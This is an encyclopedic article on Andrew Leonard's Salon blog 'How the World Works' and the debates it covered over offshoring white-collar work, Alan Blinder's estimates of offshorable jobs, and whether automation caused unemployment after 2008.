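# Andrew Leonard's "How the World Works": offshoring, automation and jobs

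## The column and the economic argument behind it

*How the World Works* was a blog about globalization that the American journalist Andrew Leonard wrote for the online magazine Salon from 7 December 2005 to 23 September 2011. Its subjects ranged from solar panels to the World Trade Organization to the US debt ceiling. In a 2006 post on the economist Alan Blinder, Leonard discussed what happens to people in a rich country when someone abroad can do their jobs for less. He asked much the same question about robots in a 2014 Salon article, after the blog had ended. Most economists had a standard, partly correct answer to both worries: some people lose, but the country as a whole comes out ahead.

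### Leonard before the column

Leonard came to economics from technology reporting. In 1995 he reviewed the newly launched Salon for another online magazine and complained that its articles were too long to enjoy on a screen. Within months he was freelancing for Salon. About a year later it hired him as its first full-time reporter, to cover the internet. He recalled this when he left the magazine (Leonard 2014, *How I switched sides in the technology wars*). Scott Rosenberg, his first editor there, dates his arrival to early 1997 (Rosenberg 2005, *Working press*).

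In September of that year, eight years before the column began, Leonard published *Bots: The Origin of New Species*, a book about software that takes on human chores. Publishers Weekly describes bots as autonomous programs that do "online grunt work", such as fetching information or keeping users company. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews found Leonard by turns enthusiastic and cautious about them.

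Leonard also wrote early on about open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. In March 2000 Salon began to publish his history of the movement chapter by chapter, inviting programmers to correct it as he wrote (Salon, 2000). Rosenberg says Salon dropped the unfinished project when the magazine's business declined.

Leonard's writing on offshoring had drawn criticism from readers as early as 2004, when he wrote an article about Lou Dobbs, the CNN anchor who campaigned against companies that sent jobs abroad. Leonard suggested that Americans might have to live on less and learn from the developing world. One reader replied sarcastically in Salon's *Letters* (2004) that Americans could start by establishing a caste system, then a dictatorship that forbids independent unions. The reader's serious point was that low wages abroad can reflect a lack of rights as well as a willingness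 to work hard.

By the time he left Salon in 2014, Leonard described his career there as a "slow, painful transition from cheerleader to critic", and the column falls in the middle of that transition. He wrote that he still loved technology but now wondered when all the change would bring a better deal for labor and less inequality.

### Launch and method

The column appeared when Americans were already worried about losing office jobs to India. Project Syndicate's *Fear and Loathing in the First World* gives a rough measure of this worry by counting newspaper stories that contained the words "outsourcing", "jobs" and "India". The count rose from 39 in 1999 to 749 in 2003, and reached 1,208 in the first half of 2004. These figures measure press coverage, not job losses. The anxiety had spread well beyond factory towns. In spring 2006 the Boston Fed, the central bank's regional branch, warned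 New England, which had lost its shoe factories and textile mills, that this time the effects might reach any industry.

Leonard opened with three items: a post on Detroit's troubles, an introduction to the project, and *The polysilicon intersection* (2005), which is a good example of how he worked. Polysilicon is a purified form of silicon used in both computer chips and solar panels. Its price had risen from $25 a kilogram in 2004 to about $80. High oil prices and European subsidies had raised demand for solar power, so a Norwegian solar company bought a Japanese-owned polysilicon producer to secure its own supply. The producer then announced that it would stop selling to chip companies, at a time when China's booming chip industry depended heavily on imported polysilicon. Leonard was at first delighted that solar power had come of age, but then he read more and found analysts who expected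 the shortage to stifle its growth.

Leonard kept returning to polysilicon. In a March 2008 Salon post, he discussed a Washington Post report on Chinese polysilicon plants that were cutting corners on toxic waste, a danger he had mentioned on the first day. In *Solar power gets a break* (2009), he passed on an analyst's view that cheaper polysilicon could make large solar plants competitive with gas and wind. In *Polysilicon is a harsh mistress* (2009), he went back to a forecast he had relayed more than three years earlier, that high prices would strangle solar power, and wrote, "That didn't happen." Low prices were now hurting companies that had bet on panels made without much polysilicon.

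The column's motto was "A conversation about globalization", and Leonard treated it as one. On the column's second day, in *A pro-globalization minifesto* (2005), he tried to reclaim the word "globalization" from its critics. He argued that global warming demands collective action by all countries, and that treaties to achieve it are globalization too. A reader objected that the word was a neoliberal cover for low wages. Leonard answered a month later in *Smash the Consensus!* (2006), having just read the first chapter of a book on trade by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Charlton. He thought the reader was describing the Washington Consensus, the package of privatization, budget discipline, freer trade and deregulation that the International Monetary Fund and others had urged on poor countries. He distinguished this from globalization itself, which he considered an "inevitable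 process" by which economies become more integrated.

In that reply, Leonard conceded that the policies had often served American companies at the expense of the poor. He also asserted in one sentence that the process was inevitable, and did not defend the claim there. This assumption is important because it rules out any argument for slowing the process and leaves only the question of how to share its gains and losses.

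By the column's first anniversary, Leonard had written 621 posts, about 1.7 a day. In *One kazillion Google searches and counting* (2006), he reported that no issue had brought more pushback from readers than the balance between free trade and protectionism, the use of tariffs and other barriers to shield domestic jobs from foreign competition.

### From trade to the debt ceiling

In the same anniversary post, Leonard noticed with some surprise that he had averaged a post a week on the housing industry, an early sign of where the column was heading. The link was China, which he had studied before he became a technology reporter. He explained in *A farewell to How the World Works* (2011) that he had come to see the economic relationship between the United States and China as Americans "pulling cash out of their homes to buy stuff from China". He began to ask what would happen to the world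 economy if house prices fell, and not long afterward they did.

Leonard (2008) wrote in *Three candles for How the World Works* on 6 December 2008, three months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, that his blog "more or less about 'globalization'" had become a chronicle of economic catastrophe. The presidential campaign that year had made economic policy his beat, and he kept writing about it. By the summer of 2011 his titles included "Why the debt ceiling must, and will, be raised", "The debt ceiling constitutional magic trick" and "How unemployment got so bad, so fast". Salon lists them without dates, but their subjects place them during that summer's fight in Congress over the federal borrowing limit.

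Leonard closed the column on 23 September 2011 and gave it a mixed review. Readership had grown throughout and peaked during the debt-ceiling fight, but writing three or more posts a day left him little time for reporting or thought, and he had begun to repeat himself. He wrote that How the World Works had turned into "How Washington Doesn't Work". He stayed at Salon for another three years under his own byline.

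Gaps in Salon's archive of *How the World Works* make it hard to say what the column usually argued. The listing runs to at least 77 pages of 24 entries, or more than 1,800 entries. Page 77 has one title, and its other 23 entries show only Leonard's name. Pages 5, 20 and 22 have four titles each, which makes 13 titles in 96 entries across the four pages. Another version of the listing looks complete because every entry has a title, but it omits the farewell post and places side by side four posts that page 5 separates with untitled ones. Evidence of how often Leonard wrote about offshoring or machines, or whether he changed his mind between posts, therefore has to come from individual posts rather than the listing.

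### Why trade and machines raise the same question

People in this debate often said "outsourcing" when they meant "offshoring". Outsourcing is handing work to another firm, at home or abroad. Offshoring is moving work to another country, whether to a supplier or to the firm's own office there. An Ohio bank that hires a local cleaning company is outsourcing. If it opens its own call center in Bangalore, it is offshoring. If it pays a company in India to answer its phones, it is doing both.

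The case for letting work move abroad rests on comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo, a London stockbroker turned economist, set out in 1817, as Baylor University's *David Ricardo and the Corn Laws* recounts. It holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more cheaply, a claim that Al Majalla's *The Free-Trade Paradox* rightly calls counterintuitive. In an invented example, an American can produce six designs or six programs in a day, and an Indian can produce one design or three programs. The American is better at both, but has to give up one design to produce an extra program, while the Indian gives up only a third of a design. Now suppose one American switches from programs to designs for a day, and three Indians switch from designs to programs. The American produces six more designs and six fewer programs, and the Indians together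 produce nine more programs and three fewer designs. The world ends up with three more of each, and nobody has worked any longer.

The trouble is in the American's switch. The arithmetic has a programmer becoming a designer overnight, at no cost.

To see what happens when the switch is harder, suppose an employer finds a way to get a $50,000-a-year job done for $30,000 a year, either by paying someone in India or by using a machine. The remaining $20,000 a year goes to buyers as lower prices, to owners as profit, or to both. The country's gain depends on what the displaced worker does next.

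| What happens to the worker | Buyers and owners | Worker | Country as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a $40,000 job at once | +$20,000 | −$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Finds a $40,000 job at once, and the winners pay back the loss | +$10,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Is idle for the year | +$20,000 | −$50,000 | −$30,000 |

The last column follows a simple rule. If the old wage is *w*, the cheaper way of doing the job costs *c* and the new job pays *v*, then the winners gain *w* − *c* and the worker loses *w* − *v*. The net gain is *v* − *c*, which does not depend on the old wage. The country comes out ahead if the worker's new job pays more than the replacement costs, and behind if it pays less.

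How long the worker is unemployed matters as much as what the new job pays. With these numbers, a worker who spends three months looking for the $40,000 job earns $30,000 in the first year, and the country breaks even. If the search takes a full year, the country loses $30,000 and then needs three years of $10,000 gains to recover it. If the worker never finds another job, the loss recurs every year. Unemployment pay moves part of the loss from the worker to taxpayers without changing these totals.

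Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines or software doing work that people were paid to do. In the table it looks the same as joblessness from offshoring, so an argument about one easily turns into an argument about the other. With offshoring, however, the $30,000 goes to a worker in a poorer country, while with automation it goes to the people who build and run the machine. The two also differ politically, because a tariff can keep out foreign goods but does not affect a machine built in the next town.

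Economists who were relaxed about both relied on the compensation argument. The $20,000 goes back into the economy. Buyers spend what they save on something else, owners spend or invest their profit, and the extra demand creates new jobs for the people who lost the old ones. Econlib's *Outsourcing 1* (2004) quotes the journalist Clay Risen making a claim of this kind about offshoring: some workers may lose their jobs in the short term, but domestic businesses and their workers benefit over the medium and long terms.

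This is plausible as a claim about totals in normal times, but much weaker as a promise to any particular person. The new jobs may be in another city, need other skills, or arrive two years late, and in a slump people may hold on to their savings instead of spending them. Defenders of trade admitted some of this. The economist Brad DeLong, writing for Project Syndicate, summarized the standard view that he shared with Gregory Mankiw, an adviser to President George W. Bush. This view, the first row of the table, is that offshoring almost surely creates more winners than losers, but that those who lose their jobs will almost surely find "that their skills are worth less".

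The compensation argument differs from actual compensation, the $10,000 payment in the second row. New spending might create a job for the displaced worker without anyone intending it, but the payment happens only if a government taxes the winners and hands over the money. In *Coddling winners, trampling losers* (2006), Leonard blogged from the video of a one-day conference on comparative advantage as if it were live. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, had held the conference two weeks before. He singled out a remark by Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat, that anyone who supports more trade must compensate the people who lose by it, and that tax and spending policy had for some time been "giving more to the winners, and less to the losers". Leonard noted that this point had come up repeatedly in his blog.

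Paul Samuelson, the Nobel laureate who spoke on the first panel, raised a more awkward objection, that America's total income can itself fall. In the example of the designers and programmers, if the Indians learn to produce three designs a day instead of one, both countries must give up one design for each extra program. Neither side then gains by specializing, and the Americans lose whatever they used to gain from the trade. Samuelson's own example was China. In a passage that The Nation's *Defunct Economists* quotes, he warned that inventions there could mean "permanent lost per capita real income" for the United States. He also did not expect the winners at home to make up everyone else's losses.

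In his anniversary post that December, Leonard still wrote that global trade was fundamentally a good thing and that withdrawing from the world economy would do more harm than good, although he said that what the United States practiced as "free trade" was not a good thing. He admitted that there was no other issue on which he was "as fundamentally unsure of what I think myself".

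## The 2006 post on offshoring white-collar work

Nine months before he admitted that uncertainty, Leonard had written about the offshoring of office work in *Surviving American capitalism*, a short Salon post published on 23 March 2006. Much of the post is quotation. Leonard had read an essay by Blinder that forecast that a huge amount of white-collar work would move abroad, and a newspaper column by Harold Meyerson that took the forecast as a reason to overhaul American companies. He had some sympathy with both but doubted that the country would act on either.

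Salon's copy of the post has no byline, but strong circumstantial evidence points to Leonard as its author. Rosenberg had announced the column as Leonard's blog three months earlier, and Paper Tiger Tail's *Salon's "How the World Works"* (2006) named him as the column's author that June. The first page of Salon's listing credits him with 23 of its 24 entries. The post also reads like a daily blogger's work. The writer passes on a tip from Brad DeLong, answers a letter about an earlier post and imagines readers groaning "there he goes again".

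### Blinder's third industrial revolution

Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, was responding to Gregory Mankiw, who had caused an uproar in February 2004 by calling offshoring just the latest kind of gain from trade. In *Offshoring*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, Blinder (2006) accepted Mankiw's economics but argued that Mankiw had badly underestimated the scale of the change. Fewer than a million American service jobs had gone abroad so far, less than the country normally lost in two weeks, but Blinder was worried about the next few decades.

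Economists had traditionally assumed that a country could trade only what fitted in a box, which included cars but not haircuts. Blinder thought the internet had made this test obsolete, because it could deliver many services as easily as a ship carries boxes. He proposed separating "personal" services, such as nursing or child care, which need the worker to be present, from "impersonal" services, such as typing or financial analysis, which can reach the customer electronically with little loss of quality. This distinction has little to do with education. Taxi drivers and airline pilots are both safe from offshoring, while typists and security analysts are both exposed to it. If Blinder was right, the usual advice to displaced workers, to get more schooling, could not be enough on its own.

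Blinder called the change a third industrial revolution. The first had moved Americans from farms to factories, and the second from factories to services. In 1810 about 84% of the workforce farmed, and by 2006 fewer than 2% did, yet the number of farm workers was about 2 million in both years. Neither revolution had caused mass unemployment, and he did not expect the third to. He expected exposed occupations to shrink as a share of the workforce and people to find other things to do.

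Those other things might pay badly. Blinder borrowed an idea from the economist William Baumol, who had noticed that some services hardly ever become more productive. Playing a Mozart quartet takes as many musician-hours now as it did in 1790. As productivity and wages rise elsewhere, such services become relatively more expensive, and customers tend to buy relatively less of them. If offshoring also pushes displaced workers into these jobs, pay is likely to fall unless demand grows fast enough to absorb them, so offshoring may hurt even hairdressers, whose jobs can't move to India.

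Blinder rejected trade barriers, partly because nobody can inspect every electronic delivery the way customs officers can stop a ship. He wanted better unemployment insurance, retraining, health cover and pensions, and schools that prepared children for jobs in personal services. He also warned that displaced professionals would be less passive and more vocal than the factory workers before them, and that open trade might come under great strain.

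### Meyerson's proposals and Leonard's reply

Meyerson (2006), an editor at *The American Prospect*, discussed the essay in *Will Your Job Survive?*, published in the Washington Post on 22 March. Blinder had roughly estimated that the service jobs at risk would number two to three times the 14 million jobs in manufacturing. Meyerson added the factory jobs and arrived at 42 to 56 million. He acknowledged that not all of these jobs would move abroad, but expected the people doing them to compete with others who would work for much less. He argued that American workers were already getting little of the economy's growth, since median household income had risen 1.6% between 2001 and 2004 while productivity rose 11.7%.

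He proposed that government and pension funds invest in infrastructure, energy efficiency and worker training to draw industry back home. He also wanted unions to organize the nearly 50 million private-sector workers whose jobs cannot move, in fields such as health care, construction and retail, and he wanted those workers to get better training. Finally, he proposed giving employees and the public seats on company boards so that their representatives could limit offshoring.

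Econlib (2006) objected that Meyerson had reversed Blinder's argument, and quoted Blinder as writing that offshoring was no long-run threat to the American standard of living. That sentence comes from *Fear of Offshoring* (Blinder 2005), a longer draft of the essay. The Foreign Affairs version omits it and adds a condition, saying that the world is likely to gain "so long as it makes the necessary economic and social adjustments". Econlib was right that Blinder did not want to restrict offshoring. But the published essay was less reassuring than the draft, and Leonard doubted that its condition would be met.

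Leonard set out Meyerson's proposals and called them "all well and good", but suspected that things would have to get much worse before politicians took on the structure of American capitalism. He then made the same correction as Econlib, that Blinder's essay never mentions limiting offshoring, and quoted the passage against trade barriers at length. He knew that some of his readers would hear another economist bleating that protectionism does not work.

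Leonard was inclined to agree with one reader, who had written that the country lacked the political will to pay for the social programs it would need. "Trade wars and punitive tariffs appear inevitable", he wrote, particularly as white-collar workers, who had a higher political profile, began to feel the competition. He found it hard to argue with Blinder's conclusion that rich countries were unprepared, and added that they were just as unprepared for an energy shortage or climate change.

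Leonard predicted tariffs but did not recommend them. He had just quoted Blinder's reasons for thinking barriers to electronic trade would fail, so by his own account white-collar workers would bring about a policy that could not protect them. He also went further than Blinder, who saw strain on open trade as a risk that a better safety net might reduce.

The existing safety net partly supported his pessimism. In *Offshoring*, a paper for a Harvard symposium, Blinder (2007) reported that the federal program for workers displaced by trade had opened only about 53,500 new cases of financial aid in fiscal 2006, and that it still needed to cover service workers. He also asked why someone who loses a job to trade should get more help than someone who loses it to technology, and suggested helping both.

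That June, Leonard wrote about a labor law China was drafting, in a post that Paper Tiger Tail quotes. The law would make workers harder to fire and increase their severance pay. Leonard thought it would substantially strengthen their rights if the government enforced it. This related to a reader's complaint in 2004 that low wages abroad partly reflect missing rights.

### How Blinder counted the jobs

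Blinder first made his estimate by industry, which was crude because not everyone in an industry has to work on site. Hospitals need surgeons there, for example, but medical records can be typed up elsewhere. He therefore redid the estimate by occupation, and by 2007 he was citing a total of 30 to 40 million potentially offshorable jobs.

Blinder (2009) explains the method in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* He and a research assistant went through 817 occupations, using a database that describes the tasks and activities in each. They first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If not, they asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues or equipment and, if so, whether the whole work unit had to be in the country. They used the answers to sort the occupations into four groups.

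| Group | Where the work has to happen | Examples | Jobs in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | Anywhere | Programmers, data-entry keyers, actuaries | 8.2 million |
| Offshorable | With the work unit, which can be abroad | Most factory workers, credit analysts | 20.7 million |
| Hard to offshore | With the work unit, which must be in the US | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 8.8 million |
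| Non-offshorable | At a particular US location | Doctors, taxi drivers, child care workers | 92.6 million |

The first two groups make up 22.2% of all jobs. Adding the more movable part of the third group brings the share to 25.6%, or 33.4 million jobs, and adding the whole third group brings it to 29%, or 37.8 million. These totals include factory jobs as well as office jobs, since nearly all factory jobs are in the second group.

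Blinder admitted that the rankings were matters of judgment. He had tried to build a mechanical index from the same database, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with his own, and it put telemarketers among the harder jobs to move. He then hired a human resources professional to rate the occupations independently. He reports that he and the professional agreed on whether a job could move at all in roughly 80% of cases, with a kappa of 0.79. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement.) But his own table shows agreement on 587 of 799 occupations, or 73%, and yields a kappa of about 0.44, which is moderate agreement.

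A larger check at Harvard Business School had better results. Teams made up of 901 MBA students rated the same occupations, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with Blinder's. They estimated that between 21% and 42% of jobs were offshorable. So people who apply Blinder's criteria get roughly his answer, but this only tests which jobs could move, not how many will.

### The objections

Blinder's critics often treated his number as a forecast of losses. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, responded to the earlier, larger estimate. It described Blinder's thesis as one in three American jobs "being shipped overseas" and called the estimate probably ten times too high. ITIF argued that Blinder had overstated how many jobs were tradable and what share of those would leave, and had left out the jobs that growing service exports would create.

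Blinder answered in 2007 that he was "not—repeat, not" claiming that 30 to 40 million Americans would lose their jobs. The number measured exposure to foreign competition, and he called the actual amount of future offshoring unknowable. He was also dumbstruck that ITIF thought jobs not at risk in 2006 would probably still be safe in twenty years, because communications technology was bound to improve. His reply is good on which jobs are tradable but weaker on how many will leave, because in the same paper he wrote that he suspected "tens of millions of jobs" would be lost over several decades, before counting any gains. That is a loose forecast, but his critics were entitled to hold him to it.

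In *Blinder on Offshoring*, Mankiw objected that the same jobs were "equally onshorable". If an American firm can buy accounting from India, an Indian firm can buy it from America, and exchange rates will adjust until exports grow along with imports. Richard Baldwin, a trade economist writing for VoxEU, added that countries often sell each other similar services because individual firms are good at different things. In his data, American imports of computing and other business services grew from 1980 to 2003, but exports grew too, and the United States ran a surplus.

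Blinder had already conceded much of this. He expected some onshoring and thought zero was a reasonable estimate of the net job loss. He was concerned about the gross losses, which would force people to move from one occupation to another. A trade surplus helps these people only if they can do the new export jobs.

Mankiw also thought that a transition spread over 30 years, the period Blinder had mentioned at Harvard, would hurt less because older workers could retire from shrinking industries while younger ones trained for growing ones. Blinder's own figures support this argument. If all 40 million exposed jobs left over 30 years, about 1.3 million would go each year. Ordinary gross job losses were more than 500,000 a week, or 26 million a year, so offshoring would add about 5%. Blinder's best answer was that changing occupations is much harder than changing jobs. A laid-off accountant can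 normally look for another accounting job, but not if accounting is moving abroad.

They also disagreed about wages. Blinder found that workers in the most offshorable occupations earned 13 to 14% less than their education would predict, which surprised him because so little offshoring had happened. The evidence is thin, since only one of the seven groups he compared with a baseline showed a statistically significant effect, and only narrowly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Offshoring's Impact* quotes Jagdish Bhagwati of Columbia, Blinder's opponent at the symposium, as saying that many studies had found a negligible effect of trade with poor countries on American real wages. The Economic Policy Institute, by contrast, estimated that trade had increased earnings inequality by roughly 7% in 2006.

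From the left, Dean Baker asked why a free trader should be rattled only when educated people lost their jobs. Blinder wanted to train Americans for face-to-face professions, such as brain surgery, that were sheltered from foreign competition. Baker pointed out that this shelter was a policy choice, since the country could admit more foreign surgeons just as it admitted dishwashers and nannies. This is a fair objection to a forecast that treats "personal" jobs as naturally safe.

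Despite the alarm over offshoring, Blinder's policy views had barely changed. According to Mankiw, someone at a dinner after the debate asked Blinder whether he now favored any policies that he had not favored a decade earlier. Blinder thought about it and said no.

### What happened to the jobs

In 2019 the economist Adam Ozimek revisited Blinder's list. Of 26 highly offshorable occupations with usable data, 15 had added jobs over the previous decade and 11 had cut them, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Together they had eliminated fewer than 200,000 jobs. Data entry had declined, but the number of actuaries had grown. Ozimek's analysis, published as Economic Innovation Group's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2023), found no relationship between Blinder's ranking and greater job loss, but a growing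 one between the ranking and remote work. Blinder had identified jobs that people could do remotely, and much of that remote work turned out to be done within the United States.

Blinder largely accepted this. In a 2019 remark reprinted by Governing, he said that in retrospect he had "missed the boat" in thinking that the gap in labor costs would send the work to India "rather than to South Dakota". He had used South Dakota himself in 2007, as an example of a place to which a New York bank might outsource its back office without offshoring anything. In 2019 he said that moving work abroad had other costs that people had not thought much about at the time.

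These results are strong evidence against tens of millions of job losses, but they do not show that little offshoring took place. An occupation can grow at home while even more of its new jobs go abroad, and Blinder had warned that official data would never count jobs that might otherwise have been American. The Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that no regular statistics counted the workers who had lost jobs to offshoring. Oldenski (2019) explains that causes are also hard to separate because technology and changes in demand affect employment at the same time. Software, for example, may have eliminated some of the missing data-entry jobs.

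Blinder's 30 years are also not over. Anna Stansbury of MIT said in Fortune in 2022 that companies had already offshored call centers and some software work, but not yet many jobs that require higher education. She thought remote work could change that, since a job done from home can often be done from another country.

Factory towns had a much harder time. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas by how heavily their industries competed with Chinese imports. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to that competition. The most exposed areas also had higher unemployment and lower wages. In a later interview reposted by Relaxed Focus (2017), Autor said that if economists had realized how traumatic the pace of change would be, the country would have had much better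 policies to help those workers and places.

In a follow-up, *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues found that total employment in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, mostly because young people and immigrants took service jobs there. Adjustment did happen across generations, as Mankiw had expected, but few of the former factory workers moved into service jobs, and as a group they never fully recovered their lost earnings. Blinder had worried about this kind of transition, though here it came from trade in goods rather than the offshoring of services.

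### The trade wars

The trade wars Leonard wrote about began in 2018, twelve years after his post, when President Trump put tariffs on steel, aluminum and a wide range of Chinese goods. China retaliated. In 2025 Trump put tariffs on goods from nearly every country.

White-collar workers were not the main force behind the tariffs, though there had been some reason to expect that they would be. In a May 2004 poll cited in Palley's *Globalization and IT* (2006), 69% of Americans said outsourcing hurt the economy. By 2007, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted as Prospect Park Project's *Free Trade* (2007), Blinder's numbers were "electrifying Democratic candidates" and Barack Obama had spent an hour with him. But the mass displacement of professionals that was expected to turn this anxiety into a political force did not happen. Trump later promoted the tariffs largely as a way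 to bring back factories.

The tariffs applied to goods, so they also did little for office workers. A tax on imported steel does not protect an accountant whose work goes to India over the internet. Leonard was right that protectionism would return, but wrong about which workers it would involve.

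## Machines and unemployment, from the column to 2014

American unemployment roughly doubled after the 2008 financial crash, and within a few years commentators were asking whether machines had taken some of the missing jobs. Leonard often wrote about unemployment in this period. Salon's listing of the column includes "How unemployment got so bad, so fast" and "The end of the recovery?", and his other titles from late summer 2011 include "What Obama should do on jobs" and "The war against the unemployed". Several of these titles imply that politicians could fix unemployment or make it worse. None of the nearby titles mentions robots or automation.

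Titles are too short to show whether Leonard mainly blamed weak demand, policy, trade or machines. The Week's *The 'horrific' August jobs report* gives a little more evidence, because it quotes his reaction to the official figures for August 2011, when the economy added no jobs and unemployment stayed at 9.1%. Leonard pointed out that a strike at the telephone company Verizon had temporarily taken 45,000 jobs out of the count, and that governments had cut another 17,000. Adding these back gives a gain of 62,000, about what economists had forecast, but doesn't explain why unemployment had been high for three years.

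Leonard made his clearest arguments about machines in 2013 and 2014, after the column had ended. Salon ran an article about robots in May 2009, *The future of manufacturing*, but Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's former labor secretary, wrote it.

### Clark's forecast and Obama's cash machines

Reich had toured an American factory with two employees and 400 robots, and he expected those two jobs to disappear too. He cited a count showing that 20 large economies together lost 22 million factory jobs between 1995 and 2002. China lost 15% of its factory jobs, a bigger share than the United States did, so low wages abroad could not be the whole explanation. Reich still expected new kinds of work to replace the old. He wrote that a quarter of Americans held jobs missing from the Census Bureau's 1967 list of occupations. He worried more about the pay of people in hotels, hospitals and shops.

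The economic historian Gregory Clark was much gloomier that August. Mother Jones' *Robots our future* (2009) quotes his prediction of an unavoidable rise in the number of people "with no marketable skills". Unskilled workers had done well for two centuries, but in recent decades their real earnings had hardly grown while average American incomes roughly doubled. According to Appel's *Attack Of The Job Stealing Robots!*, Clark imagined more than 100 million Americans needing public assistance, paid for by very high taxes on the few people who could still compete with computers.

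Appel sided with the economics writer Ryan Avent, who thought Clark had forgotten about prices. Robots cost money to build, program and maintain. If employers want fewer people, wages fall, while heavy demand for robots makes them more expensive. Avent expected wages and robot prices to balance with plenty of low-skilled people still in work. Appel's example was clothing, which people still mostly sewed by hand because full automation cost too much.

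Avent's argument is a good answer to the claim that unskilled people will have no jobs, but it offers little reassurance about their pay. If a machine can do a job for $30,000 a year, a person can keep the job by accepting slightly less, and has to accept less again when the machine gets cheaper. The argument depends on wages falling, which was half of Clark's worry.

President Obama joined the argument on 14 June 2011, when he said in an interview that many businesses had "learned to become much more efficient with a lot fewer workers" and gave bank cash machines, or ATMs, as an example. His critics scoffed, and the history of bank tellers partly supported them. Club Troppo's *ATMs and unemployment* (2011), which took Obama's side overall, noted that American banks added 245,000 tellers between 1972 and 1980, an increase of 85%.

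ATMs were still fairly rare in the 1970s, so that decade is a weak test. The economist James Bessen compiled a longer record. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the United States had about 100,000 ATMs by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, and Bessen found that the number of tellers held steady or rose slightly over that period. A branch with ATMs needed fewer tellers, which made it cheaper to open, so banks opened more branches. Many states were also relaxing their limits on new branches. Tellers came to spend less time handling cash and more time solving customers' problems.

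Tellers are a less comforting example than they first appear, however. Their number stayed about the same while the workforce grew, so they became a smaller share of it. Teller jobs survived the cash machine for forty years, but Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show their number falling by roughly a third between 2010 and the early 2020s, as customers moved to banking online and by phone.

### The case for weak demand

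Many economists thought that machines had little to do with the unemployment of those years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Don't blame the robots* attributes the unemployment to too little spending by households, businesses and governments, and recommends policies to raise that spending. It also suggests why the robot explanation was so convincing. At any time in the past century, a reporter who visited a factory would have heard about big technical improvements over the previous four years. A reporter who visits during a slump may think those improvements explain it.

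In *Obsolete Humans?*, the journalist Lynn Parramore made the argument from timing. Unemployment rose from 4.6% in 2007 to 9.6% about two years later. A financial crisis hit in those two years, while robots did not suddenly arrive. Technology also changed quickly in the 1990s, but few people worried about it because jobs were plentiful.

VoxEU's *The Case of the US Jobless Recovery* estimates that the United States was short of 10.4 million jobs after the crash. Business activity had fallen no further in the United States than in Europe, but unemployment rose much more. European firms could buy the same machines, so machines don't explain the difference well. VoxEU instead points to weak output and to a shift of power from workers to managers, who had become quicker to fire people when profits fell.

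Parramore also drew on the economist William Lazonick, who blamed what companies did with their profits. Automation makes a firm more profitable, and the firm can then spend the money on retraining workers or give it to shareholders and executives. Japan led the world in robots, but Japanese firms were much less inclined to lay people off, so they taught their existing workers to program and repair the machines. This suggests that a robot's effect on workers can depend on who employs them. The argument is weaker as a general rule, since a firm can only retrain people if it still has work for them.

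Later events strongly supported the demand explanation. By late 2019 American unemployment had fallen to 3.5%, the lowest in about fifty years, even though companies had kept buying robots and software. If machines had been the main cause of the joblessness, unemployment should have stayed high.

The unemployment rate does not measure what jobs pay. Bessen, who was not pessimistic about jobs, thought new technology had left many workers' wages stagnant because they could not easily learn to use it. Parramore recalled that even Ricardo, the originator of comparative advantage, first argued that machinery would not harm workers, then changed his mind in the third edition of his book.

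### Leonard turns on Silicon Valley

By 2013 Leonard was more concerned with inequality than with the number of jobs. That July he started from a strike on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's train system. Sarah Lacy, who edited a technology news site, had told a radio reporter that people in the industry saw life as a meritocracy, which she called more or less the opposite of unions. Leonard (2013), in *The Internet's greatest disruptive innovation*, called this arrogant but not wrong. He agreed that the internet rewarded highly skilled people, but he thought Silicon Valley was moving money from workers to owners, the reverse of what unions did.

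Leonard cited a study published by the Kansas City Federal Reserve of the years 1996 to 2006, when most offices went online. Low-income households' real incomes did not rise over that decade, and incomes kept up with productivity for at most the top tenth of households. Leonard then interviewed the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who said technology had played a "really important role" in growing inequality, along with weaker unions, tax changes and globalization. Acemoglu was describing job polarization, in which employment holds up in well-paid and badly paid work but shrinks in between, because computers are good at the routine tasks in middle-paid jobs.

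Leonard's figures for this came from the Associated Press. More than 1.1 million secretaries' jobs disappeared between 2000 and 2010, and the number of typists fell by 63%, travel agents by 46% and bookkeepers by 26%. The Associated Press attributed the loss of secretaries' jobs to software. But job counts alone cannot separate the effects of software from those of offshoring and recession. Blinder had put typists among the workers most exposed to offshoring, and the decade ended in a deep recession.

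Leonard knew the compensation argument and agreed that companies might put their savings to good use, but he objected that displaced workers might not find comparable jobs. Farmers had once moved into factories, and factory workers into services, but a secretary without the skills to move up now seemed more likely to "sink down than to move laterally". Acemoglu thought the Industrial Revolution had been different because its machines threatened skilled artisans, including the Luddites who smashed them, and created jobs that unskilled people could do.

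Leonard gave his opponents a fair amount of space. The economist Don Boudreaux told him that technology had never caused significant permanent unemployment, and saw no more reason to worry than there had been in 1800 or 1950. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur who had written a book on automation, admitted that earlier alarms had been false but replied that in technology "things that have never happened before happen every day". Ford is right that the past record doesn't rule out mass technological unemployment, but his argument isn't evidence that it had begun, which is what Boudreaux was asking for.

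Tim Worstall, a columnist at Forbes, went further than Boudreaux and said that jobs and incomes did not matter in themselves. He argued that people want to consume, and he saw no problem if machines made everything "cheap as spit". He expected serious disruption along the way, but thought the real danger was governments protecting existing businesses, as cities were doing against Uber. This was pure techno-optimism, the belief that new technology will leave even displaced workers better off without much political effort. But a person with no income cannot buy even cheap goods. Machines also do not make land, so rent could stay high while everything else gets cheaper.

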